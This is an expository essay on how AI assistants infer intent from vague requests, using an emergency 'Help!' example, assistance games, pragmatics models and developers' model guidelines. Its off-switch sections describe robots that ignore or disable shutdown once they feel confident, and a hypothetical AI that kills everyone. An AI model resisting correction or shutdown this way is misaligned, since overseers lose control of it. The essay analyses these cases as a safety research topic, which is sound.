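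Suppose developers test the emergency assistant in a simulator that has only one vehicle. The assistant sends that vehicle whether its objective is to maximise the chance that help arrives in time or to maximise that chance minus a penalty of 0.02 per vehicle sent. The developers give it the first objective and connect it to a city with forty vehicles. An assistant that takes this objective literally sends all forty. One that gives the two objectives equal weight sends two, and even one that gives the objective with the vehicle penalty a weight of only 1% sends four.

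Averaging works in this example because the assistant already suspects that vehicles have a downside. It works less well for something unfamiliar, which might be good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested that case in a simulated landscape. The designer's objective covered grass, dirt and a target to reach, but not lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. If lava is as likely to be valuable as harmful, its average value is neutral, and a robot that plans on averages will drive through it. The researchers instead had each robot plan for the worst of the objectives it considered possible.

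Those robots reliably avoided lava when they had a sensor for each type of terrain. They also entered it less often than literal robots when they had only raw readings and no information that lava existed. Every robot had more trouble avoiding lava when its objective depended on a program that sorted each square into grass, dirt or target, because the program could label lava as the target. A computer generated the flawed objectives, so the experiments do not show whether the method works with the mistakes human designers make.

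The paper acknowledges that planning for the worst also has a drawback, because the robot avoids an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. In an emergency, an assistant that plans this way could refuse to send a boat to the first flood it handled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that when the robot is uncertain, it should ask the designer questions as well as act cautiously.

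### When the machine has learned enough

The main objection to the off-switch result follows from the result itself. The robot defers while the person makes fewer mistakes than it does, but everything the person does helps the robot make fewer mistakes. Once the robot has learned what it can from people, it has no further reason to let them overrule it. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

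Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) presents the objection as a dialogue. An AI is certain that it should fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but it is unsure what the colour is and guesses blue. The humans argue that it should let them shut it down because they know more about the colour than it does. The AI asks them what the colour is, hears that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

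Deferring to a person who sometimes errs is worth 6 − 10e. If the robot could find out whether the plan was good before acting, it would avoid the person's errors and get the full 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

Defenders can answer that this is harmless if the machine has learned correctly. It would then do what the person wanted, and stopping it by mistake would leave the person worse off, as with the toddler in the car. One commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about the limits of the off-switch result, says the danger comes from a machine whose model is wrong. The model might be wrong about how people's behaviour reflects their values, or might leave their real values out of the possibilities it considers. More evidence then makes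 the machine more confident without making it right, as happened with the paperclips.

High stakes can keep a robot deferring for longer than the simple threshold suggests. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that its plan will gain 10 points, but there is a 1% chance of a disaster that loses 500. Acting is worth 4.9 points on average, and deferring is worth more unless the person errs over a third of the time. If the possible gain and loss were equal, the same robot would stop deferring at an error rate of 1%. But this protection works only if the robot has counted the disaster as a possibility, so it fails in the same cases as before.

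The disagreement is partly about what designers should aim for. Astral Codex Ten distinguishes an AI so good that nobody would want to stop it from one that people can stop and redirect when it goes wrong. Researchers call the latter corrigible. An assistance game with an accurate model may eventually produce an AI that nobody wants to stop. But nobody has an accurate model yet, and until someone does, people need to be able to stop the AI.

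*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that deference can also fail well before the machine has learned everything. The original game has one round, but the post's version has a hundred and gives the robot two possible actions. The person rejects the robot's plan to take one of them and tells it to switch off. In a one-round game the robot would comply, but here the other action might prove valuable over the remaining 99 rounds, so the robot stays on and proposes that instead. The post fixes this by also letting the person answer "wait", so that choosing "off" tells the robot that no other plan is worth staying on for.

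Repeated rounds also make human mistakes more likely, because a plan with many steps is hard to judge. A robot that expects some mistaken shutdowns will ignore some commands to shut down. People could approve one small step at a time, but a household robot would then have to ask before picking up each mug. In the off-switch example, asking a person who makes no mistakes is worth 4 points, so the robot would stop asking if the penalty for each question were higher than that. Once the robot was 95% sure of its plan, asking would be worth only half a point.

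The robots that disobey in these examples usually pause or look for more information, and seldom carry out the plan the person has just rejected. According to the post, this suggests that corrigibility may fail gracefully. The commenter is less reassured, arguing that small steps are not necessarily safe to approve, because someone asked to approve individual bits sent over the internet would have no idea what they were agreeing to. The commenter also points out that an assistance game lets people correct the robot's beliefs about its goal, but not the way it forms those beliefs. A speaker could convince the emergency assistant that they had asked for one ambulance, yet be unable to change its assumption that frightened people play down their injuries.

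### Building houses with AssistanceZero

The commenter also doubted that anyone could build such a machine with deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. Until recently, the experiments offered little evidence against this doubt because they had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used the building game Minecraft to create an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the blueprint. They score one point for each correct block placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

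An assistant trained with a standard trial-and-error algorithm learned to build almost nothing. Its uncertainty about the goal led it to under-respond, because most of its early moves were wrong and lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

In their own algorithm, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a separate search program uses those predictions to plan its actions. Training also requires a simulated person. After three minutes, real people had finished 25% of a house, while simulations that assumed people play almost perfectly had finished about 80%. The best simulation, which combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions, had finished 26%.

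With that simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or remove from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper, much as developers train language models on example answers, saved the person only about four blocks. Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. The players also needed significantly fewer actions to build their houses with the new assistant than alone.

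The players were most impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others, though nobody had programmed it to understand that gesture. An emergency assistant that responded to "No, stop!" in the same way would recall every vehicle it had sent, not just the first.

This is good evidence that an assistance game can work with a very large number of goals, but weaker evidence about safety. The houses came from the same collection as those in training, so the assistant's idea of what people might want was roughly right, and the objections depend on whether it is. A misplaced block also carries only a one-point penalty and takes one action to remove, and the assistant had no off switch to protect.

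Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a language model this way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would score the assistant at the end on whether it had done the task. Since the score would depend on the hidden task rather than the user's approval, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive. They have not yet tested this.

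### Learning the goal from one move

A robot can get around these difficult calculations by training on thousands of simulated games. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games that a robot can solve exactly and quickly. Their example also shows how a robot that infers goals sensibly can become impossible to correct.

A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and have already put one block on top of another. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person adds a block and then the robot adds the last one.

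Suppose the robot assumes that people build as if they were alone. Someone who wants the low shape always adds a block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape does so half the time. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely if the person wants the low shape. If the robot first gave the low shape a probability *b*, its new belief is

2b / (1 + b)

If the robot's belief in the low shape starts at 0.2, it rises only to 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and finishes the tall shape. If the person puts their own block on top, the robot adds one at the side and still finishes the tall shape. Whenever the robot's initial belief in the tall shape is above two-thirds, no move by the person will lead to the low one.

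The robot can fix this by assuming that the person has thought about how it will react. Someone who wanted the tall shape could have made this clear by putting a block on top. Since the person did not, the robot infers that they want the low shape and builds it, whatever it believed at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result when every goal has its own signal and giving the signal has no downside for the person. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions available to the person and the robot.

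Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the robot by calculating its beliefs, with no human participants, and real people may not use the signals. Suppose one person in five wants the low shape, and the others put their first block on top or at the side at random. A robot that assumes people build as if alone always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The repaired robot is right only 60% of the time, because it misreads half of those who want the tall shape. It is right more often than the first robot once more than half of people choose their first block as a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the repaired robot is more responsive to people even when its model of them is inaccurate. It does at least give someone who wants the low shape a way to get it.

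"Help!" resembles the block at the side, because people shout it both when they have broken a hip and when their ladder is sliding. A speaker with time to consider what the assistant would infer might choose a more informative word. Most will not have time, so an assistant that reads too much into their choice of word could make the same mistake as the repaired robot.

### What this machine would do with the plea

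A machine of this kind that heard only the shout would ask what was wrong, assuming the beliefs and payoffs in the emergency calculation. If nobody answered, it could treat the silence as evidence too, whereas the earlier calculation had no rule for silence. Suppose that 30% of people in a medical emergency would fail to answer, compared with 10% in a fire and 2% with a trivial problem. Silence then raises the chance of a medical emergency from 50% to 89%, and the machine sends an ambulance.

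If the speaker shouts "No, stop, I just needed a hand!" while the ambulance is on its way, the chance of a trivial problem is about 96%, as before. The expected value of letting the ambulance continue is now −0.9, while that of asking another question is 5.0. The machine would ask whether the speaker was hurt and would probably recall the ambulance.

A machine that treats a request as evidence would not always obey it. A person with a head injury may insist that they are fine, and a machine that accounts for this will treat their refusal of help as weak evidence that they don't need it. Whether it should overrule them depends on how often such people are wrong and how often the machine is. If its estimates are poor, it could leave an injured person without help or send a crew to someone who had every right to refuse one.

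In an assistance game, one person's wishes define the score, so the game does nothing for other callers when a terrified parent wants every ambulance in the city. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a version for people with competing goals, but only as an idea for later work.

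## Experiments with listeners that reason about the speaker

The assistance-game example used invented percentages for how often people in each situation would shout "No, stop, I just needed a hand!" Researchers who study pragmatic inference try to derive such percentages from what else the speaker could have said.

### What hearers add to the words

The philosopher Paul Grice separated what a speaker says from what they imply. In an example from *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), a driver beside his car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver can conclude that it is probably open and has petrol to sell, although the passer-by mentions neither.

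Grice explains this by the cooperative principle, that people normally say what the purpose of the conversation requires. He divides it into maxims of quantity (give as much information as needed and no more), quality (say only what you believe and have evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear, brief and orderly). When a speaker seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for something the speaker could mean that would make the remark cooperative. If a teacher's reference for a philosophy job praises only the candidate's English and attendance, the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

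Grice thought we have similar expectations of practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Sending forty ambulances for one broken hip breaks the maxim of quantity in the same way, but someone who calls "Help!" doesn't say how many are needed, so the assistant has to infer the number.

A vague remark can also have more than one explanation. In another of Grice's examples, someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives, is told "Somewhere in the South of France", and infers that the speaker doesn't know which town. A person who shouts only "Help!" may not know what is wrong, or may have no breath for a longer sentence. Grice also points out that speakers can cancel what their words would normally imply. "Call an ambulance" suggests that one is enough, but the speaker can add "in fact, call five".

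Early work on AI safety used the same ideas. In *How to Design AIs That Understand What Humans Want*, Davey (2017) interviewed the researcher Long Ouyang, who was studying how people interpret examples that someone has chosen for them. Ouyang showed people the strings A, AAA and AAAAA and asked them what rule the strings followed. People tend to answer "an odd number of As" rather than "every string contains an A", which also fits, because they notice that AA and AAAA are missing. Suppose somebody picks three different strings at random from those that fit the rule and have one to six As. They must pick these three if the rule is an odd number of As, but would pick them one time in 20 if any number is allowed, so the examples favour the odd-number rule by 20 to 1.

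### Three situations and three things to shout

The rational speech act model applies this reasoning to words. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) describe it in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* as a way to replace prose accounts of pragmatic reasoning with ones that make numerical predictions. In the model, a literal listener considers only which situations the words fit, a speaker picks words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener reasons about the speaker's choice.

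Suppose a speaker either needs a hand, has one casualty or is in the middle of a disaster, and that these are equally likely. "Help!" fits all three situations, "call an ambulance" fits the last two, and "send everyone" fits only a disaster. Writing *s* for the situation and *u* for the words, the model is

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) if *u* fits *s*, and 0 otherwise

S₁(u | s) ∝ L₀(s | u)^β

L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s)

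L₀ is the literal listener, S₁ the speaker and L₁ the pragmatic listener. The number β measures how carefully the speaker chooses words, and the simplest version sets it to 1. The speaker then uses each phrase in proportion to how strongly it would make the literal listener believe the truth:

| | Needs a hand | One casualty | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener after "Help!" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
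| Literal listener after "call an ambulance" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Literal listener after "send everyone" | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Speaker's chance of "Help!" | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Speaker's chance of "call an ambulance" | 0 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Speaker's chance of "send everyone" | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

With one casualty, for example, "Help!" scores 0.33 and "call an ambulance" scores 0.50, which become 0.40 and 0.60 when scaled to add up to 1.

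The pragmatic listener compares how likely the speaker is to say "call an ambulance" in each situation. Someone with one casualty says it 60% of the time, and someone in a disaster says it 27% of the time. Because the situations started out equally likely, the probability of one casualty is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.27), or 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the literal listener. Someone in a disaster could have said "send everyone", so not saying it is evidence against a disaster.

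"Help!" also becomes informative. The probability that the speaker only needs a hand rises from 0.33 to 0.63, and the probability of a disaster falls to 0.11. People who want the fleet usually ask for more than help, so an assistant that reasoned this way would be much less inclined to send it.

*A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) explains that the reasoning can continue for any number of rounds. A second speaker could choose words for the pragmatic listener, and a second pragmatic listener could reason about that speaker. In this example, the extra round raises the probability of one casualty from 0.69 to 0.77, entirely because the listener assumes that the speaker thought harder about the same words.

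### What panic does to the inference

A frightened person may not compare phrases at all, which the model can represent with a lower β. According to *Colors in Context* (2017), the more reliably speakers choose the best expression, the more a listener should read into their choice of a different one.

| How the speaker chooses | One casualty, after "call an ambulance" | Disaster, after "Help!" |
|---|---|---|
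| At random among phrases that fit (β = 0) | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| In proportion to the listener's belief (β = 1) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| More carefully (β = 3) | 0.88 | 0.03 |

The pragmatic listener learns more than the literal one even when the speaker is careless. A speaker in a disaster has three true phrases to choose from, while a speaker with one casualty has only two, so "call an ambulance" is still slight evidence for one casualty.

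The table also assumes that people are equally careful in every situation, which seems unlikely. Suppose that half of people with a casualty and nine in ten people in a disaster shout "Help!" without thinking, while everyone else chooses as in the simple model. After "Help!", the probabilities are 0.38 for needing a hand, 0.27 for one casualty and 0.35 for a disaster, so the listener has learned almost nothing from the shout. An assistant that expected everyone to choose their words would put the chance of a disaster at 0.11 instead of 0.35, and could easily provide too little help.

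Panic of this kind doesn't weaken every inference. Hearing "Call an ambulance" would now raise the probability of one casualty to 0.92, because so few people in a disaster would manage to say it.

Calm speakers also shorten what they say. The model can account for this by subtracting a penalty for longer phrases. If the penalty halves the weight of each of the two longer phrases, "Help!" raises the probability of needing a hand to only 0.53 instead of 0.63. The penalty would be even higher for the person on the ladder, who has a strong reason to be brief.

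### When reading into the words helps

Grice noted that he had written his maxims as if conversation existed only to exchange information, and that the account needed to cover influencing what other people do. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) makes this change to the rational speech act model by having the speaker choose words according to how good the listener's resulting actions will be.

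They tested it with an online game in which participants guided tourists who were picking mushrooms. Colour and texture determined a mushroom's value, which only the guide knew. The guide could see the first patch a tourist would visit, and knew whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three more patches after it. For each tourist, the guide chose either an instruction to take a particular mushroom or a description such as "spotted mushrooms are worth 1". After the researchers excluded people who failed comprehension or attention checks, they had 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 participants.

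The guides generally gave instructions when a tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more. An instruction works well in the patch the guide can see but is no use in a patch without the mushroom it names, whereas a description applies in every patch. For a dispatcher, "send one ambulance to this address" is an instruction and "we are short of crews tonight" is a description.

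Sumers and colleagues then passed the advice to simulated listeners and measured how well each would do in future patches. A literal listener told to take the spotted green mushroom took it if it was there and otherwise picked at random. The pragmatic listener inferred what mushroom values would lead a guide to give that advice, and how far ahead the guide was thinking. It earned an average of 0.94 points per mushroom, compared with 0.79 for the literal listener.

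The whole improvement came from the 1,203 instructions, where inference added 0.42 points on average. On the 1,569 descriptions it lost 0.07, because the pragmatic listener allowed for exaggeration. A guide who cared only about the result might say that spotted mushrooms were worth 2 when they were worth 1, to make sure the tourist took them. But the participants nearly always told the truth, so the listener discounted accurate advice. An emergency assistant that allowed for exaggeration could make the same mistake with a caller who correctly reported that a patient was barely breathing.

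Scontras and colleagues write that the predictions of rational speech act models have consistently proved correct. But the mushroom guides did not behave as at least this version of the model predicts, because they cared about honesty as well as results. Sumers and colleagues suggest giving the model's speaker a preference for truth.

The gain from instructions is also of limited relevance to a single emergency, because it was measured in patches the guide had not seen. In the visible patch, obeying the instruction already gets the mushroom the guide chose. Similarly, if a speaker asks for one ambulance, inferring why they wanted one will mostly help with the next call.

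### Watching what the speaker does

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that infers a speaker's goal from both their instruction and their movements. For each goal the person might have, CLIPS plans how the two of them would reach it together. It then checks how well the person's actions fit that plan and uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with that plan would be to give the instruction. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible.

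In the main test, a person had to reach one of four gems behind locked doors, and the assistant could fetch keys or open doors. The researchers wrote 30 problems with instructions that were often ambiguous or incomplete. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the person's words or only the person's actions, and with two literal assistants. One literal assistant picked at random among the objects that matched the instruction, and the other picked whichever was easiest to deal with. The researchers also asked 100 people, each of whom judged 15 problems, what the assistant should do.

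| | Share of its help that was right | Share of the right help it gave | Length of plan, relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 97% | 97% | 1.00 |
| Words only | 90% | 83% | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 43% | 40% | 1.68 |
| Literal, easiest object | 65% | 54% | 1.55 |
| Literal, random object | 58% | 47% | 1.54 |
| Human judges | 83% | 85% | |

In one problem, the person asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys, and CLIPS infers which one they mean from the direction they are walking. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, so CLIPS fetches both. Fetching the second key is not an over-response, even though the person didn't ask for it, because they needed it. A literal assistant fetches only one and under-responds.

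CLIPS can also act sensibly when the person's goal is unclear. When someone asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it chooses the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want. The equivalent response to a shout of "Help!" would be to send somebody who could deal with several kinds of trouble.

In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, the person plans for both themselves and the assistant. An assistant that has so far stood still might therefore take its own inactivity as evidence that the plan did not need it, which would give it even less reason to move. CLIPS avoids this error by updating its beliefs only on what the person does. An emergency assistant that had not yet sent an ambulance would need the same safeguard, or it might conclude from its own inaction that nobody needed one.

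A second test used 25 household problems, such as setting a table. If the person lays out three plates and asks for forks and knives, the assistant should bring three of each, even though the person didn't say how many. CLIPS gave all the right help, while the literal assistant gave 70% of it. However, 13% of what CLIPS did was unnecessary or wrong.

These results reflect the value of an accurate list of goals as well as the value of inference. CLIPS had to consider only four gems or six to twelve household tasks, and it checked every one. This method becomes impractical when there are too many possible goals to check, and someone shouting from another room could want many things. The researchers also used a simulated person in the human role when they measured how long the plans took, and CLIPS could not ask questions.

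### A speaker who means only what she says

Today's language models have no separate literal listener to switch to. They learn from text in which people constantly mean more than they say, so they might infer too much from a speaker who means only what they say. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Contextual Inference Fails* with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025.

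Each model built structures out of coloured blocks for two speakers, called Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. Someone who asks for three blue blocks and then says "stack two blocks" would normally want blue again. Filling in the missing detail from context in this way was always right for Pia, but right for only four of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. After every attempt the model saw the structure the speaker had wanted, so it could learn how far to rely on such inferences with each speaker.

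With Pia, GPT followed the natural inference 98% of the time, Claude 92.4% and Gemini 88.8%. With Lisa, GPT fell to 79% and Gemini to 70%, while Claude stayed at 92.4%. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each attempt. On the incomplete instructions, GPT's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's about 0.3 and Claude's 0.1. All three still gave high ratings on Lisa's complete instructions, so the drop did not extend to everything she said.

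Persisting with the inference may have been reasonable, since it was still right a third of the time and a model that abandoned it would have had to guess among several other colours or heights. The better response was to ask, which a second experiment allowed. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. If the model's guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns 20p − 10 points on average, while asking first and then building correctly earns 5, so the model should ask whenever *p* is below 0.75. On an incomplete instruction, guessing earns an average of −3.3 points with Lisa and 10 with Pia.

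A model that knew both speakers from the start and made no building errors would therefore question Lisa 12 times and Pia never, for a total of 340 points. Always asking about missing details would score 280, and never asking would score 240. None of the three came close to the best pattern:

| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
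| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT had shown the largest drop in confidence with Lisa, but it almost never asked her anything. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every missing detail. The total of 168 questions implies only four sessions per model, so Claude's one extra question for Lisa means little. In a pilot where questions carried no penalty, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction.

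People who did the original confidence task adjusted more to the speaker. Half of them typed at least one question, although nobody answered and asking could not improve their score. The people who asked did so on 37.1% of trials with the literal speaker, who was less reliable, and on 27.5% of trials with the pragmatic one. However, this comparison leaves out the half who never asked, and the rules were different.

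When Bila and colleagues prompted the models to compare the two speakers, the models correctly identified Pia as easier to follow. They attributed this to Lisa leaving out more, although both speakers omitted details equally often. A model acting on that explanation would try to get Lisa to say more, when it should instead stop assuming that the details she omits are the same as before.

An emergency assistant will rarely get 20 instructions from one caller, and the study suggests that it may not take advantage of them even when it does. Newer models may do better.

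### When each side knows something different

In the block game, Lisa could always supply the missing colour, but in many emergencies nobody has all the information. The caller knows who is hurt, a neighbour has seen smoke and the dispatcher knows which crews are free. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) studied cooperation when no participant has all the information, using language models as the participants.

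Three directors each saw one side of a Lego structure and told a builder what to do. Only the builder could move blocks, and on each of 20 turns it chose one director's instruction to follow. Most of the models were small, such as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini.

The task itself was not too hard. A single GPT-4.1-mini builder that could see all three views, and had a list of legal moves that led to the target, finished with 92% of the blocks in place, a gain of 62 percentage points from the start. When the team could see all the views but had to work through spoken instructions, the gain fell to 10 points. When each director saw only its own side, it fell to about 6. Some of the first drop may reflect the loss of the list of moves, but communication was clearly a serious obstacle even when no model had private information.

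Telling the builder to think about what the directors meant had mixed results. With GPT-4.1-mini as the directors, this prompt raised the gain from 5.8 points to 8.7, a borderline significant difference. With GPT-5.4-mini as the directors, it had almost no effect (7.9 against 8.4). VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that the newer model already phrased its instructions so that a literal listener could follow them. The rational speech act model predicts something similar, since its speaker chooses words for a literal listener.

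The prompt helped only when the builder could also use a tool that tried out each director's instruction and estimated how much progress it would make. Without the tool, the builder did slightly worse with the prompt than without it. Its score changed by −0.1 points with the prompt and 1.4 without it when GPT-4.1-mini played the directors, and by 4.7 and 5.4 when GPT-5.4-mini did, though neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from the tool's estimates rather than a better understanding of the words.

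The researchers also proposed a measure of how well a message fills the gap between what the speaker knows and what everyone can already see:

recoverability = true content of the message / (everything in the message + everything relevant left unsaid)

Suppose the caller knows four things that the assistant does not: somebody fell, their hip hurts, they are awake, and they are in the kitchen. A caller who reports only the fall scores 1/4. One who reports all four but adds two false details scores 4/6. VanderHoeven and colleagues prove that a message is fully actionable only if it satisfies all of Grice's maxims, but this follows quite directly from requiring a score of 1. Real listeners can act on messages that score much lower. A dispatcher can send an ambulance after hearing about the fall and the address.

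Their experiments are more informative about which failures matter. Builders failed more often when directors described blocks inaccurately or kept giving instructions about a finished wall. Long messages made GPT-4.1-mini a worse builder but had no clear effect on GPT-5.4-mini. Giving two instructions at once made little difference to either model. The researchers rank false information as the worst problem, followed by irrelevance, length and ambiguity. They base this ranking on statistical significance, which depends partly on how many examples of each problem they had, so it may not reflect how much harm each problem does.

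When descriptions were inaccurate, the stronger builder found a legal move more often, but its moves were no more likely to be the right ones. Similarly, if a caller gives the wrong street, a capable emergency assistant might work out from the rest of the call that one ambulance is enough, but still send it to the wrong address.

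## The rules developers write for language models

A request for forks or a stack of blue blocks has only a few plausible meanings. A commercial assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude receives requests of every kind, often from people it knows little about, and has no list of possible goals to check them against. Its developers train it on people's judgements of its answers and write long documents in ordinary language about how they want it to behave.

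### Training on raters' judgements

A model trained only to predict text might respond to "Help!" with the next line of a short story instead of treating it as a request. OpenAI's GPT-3 was such a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained it to act on the user's intention, producing InstructGPT.

Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its own answers to the same prompt. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusted InstructGPT towards answers with high scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

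P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the prompt is "Help!", and 70% of raters prefer an answer that explains how to call an ambulance to one that asks what is wrong. The reward model can reproduce this split by scoring the first answer about 0.85 higher. A language model that maximised this score would always explain how to call an ambulance, although 30% of raters preferred the question.

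In this kind of training, OpenAI told raters to reward answers to the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had worded it badly, so the model doesn't learn to take every request literally. But the raters had usually not written the prompt, so they were guessing what the user wanted, and the model learned to satisfy their guesses. OpenAI also told them to mark down answers that assumed context the task did not imply, and to accept a request for clarification when an instruction was too confusing.

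Raters preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably, so it improved at both following the wording and inferring intent. But the raters judged the answers without seeing what happened to anyone who relied on them, and a confident answer can look better than a clarifying question.

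### Two documents and one plea

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. It wrote the document mainly for Claude to read, and uses it in training. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules, because rules can fail in situations that nobody foresaw. It also worries about what a model learns from a rule that serves no purpose. If Claude had to recommend professional help whenever somebody raised an emotional topic, even when this did not help them, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person.

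OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. These values work within a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within what developers allow. OpenAI says it does not want models to pursue the good of humanity independently, because the company would then be deciding moral questions for many people.

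The two companies largely agree on how literally to read a request. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret what people ask for "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one could be too literal. Changing an essay's content would be too liberal if the person asked for better flow, because they probably don't want different arguments.

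*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes at length a similar warning from the new Model Spec. A model that takes requests purely literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides" what they really want replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI's model may consider how users would react to facts they have overlooked, and may point those facts out. It must not act as if users have already made the decision it predicts they would eventually make.

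For the person with a tight chest who asks only for water, this means helping with the water, explaining that they may be having a heart attack, and offering to call an ambulance. The constitution leads to much the same response, since Anthropic wants Claude to care about users' wellbeing while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives.

The documents also cover standards that people don't think to mention. Anthropic gives the example of a programmer who presumably wants Claude to keep using the same programming language. In the plea, such standards would include leaving some ambulances for the neighbours. OpenAI places more emphasis on showing users what the model has assumed. In an example described by Infobae, the model is helping someone compare job offers and remembers that they like predictable hours. It may use this preference as long as it tells the user about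 the assumption and lets them correct it.

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and the model has access to an old order confirmation in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy before ordering. Ignoring the allergy would be wrong, but so would telling the restaurant about it without asking. thezvi finds this example odd, and complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already settle, so they teach little about difficult cases. The plea for help is a difficult case because an assistant that has seen an email about the speaker's heart condition should presumably ask before telling the ambulance crew, but a speaker who has collapsed cannot give permission.

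Anthropic wants Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one the user asked about, but not necessarily to fix them. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) imagined a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. To prevent this, it wanted the model to consider which actions depend most on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. According to thezvi, the new version also forbids the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the work. Under that rule, an emergency assistant limited to two vehicles could not ask another program to send the other 38.

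Both companies want the model to ask when a request is truly unclear, but not to ask constantly. Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so it suggests that Claude find a way to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that are easy to reverse. It considers a pause most worthwhile just before a destructive action. For the plea, this favours sending one ambulance, which the assistant can recall, and asking questions while it travels. The assistant would need confirmation before emptying the city.

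OpenAI's rule on changes of mind can also lead the model to ask before acting. thezvi describes a user who has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The model checks with the user and places the order only if they explicitly override the earlier instruction. By the same reasoning, if someone had once told their assistant never to call an ambulance because of the bill, and now shouted "Help!", the assistant would ask before calling one. Asking respects the speaker's control over the assistant, but the delay could be dangerous if they were badly hurt.

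A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict the topics Claude discusses, but not so far that a user in danger is left without help. Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ with sharper focus on ethics and safety* reports that Claude should direct people to emergency services or give basic safety guidance when life is at risk. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI likewise wanted the model to offer safety information to someone in imminent danger, but to keep its help within the conversation and take no direct action unprompted. Both rules mainly suit an assistant that can only talk. An assistant able to send ambulances could do much more, and since "Help!" is itself a request, sending a single ambulance would not obviously count as unprompted.

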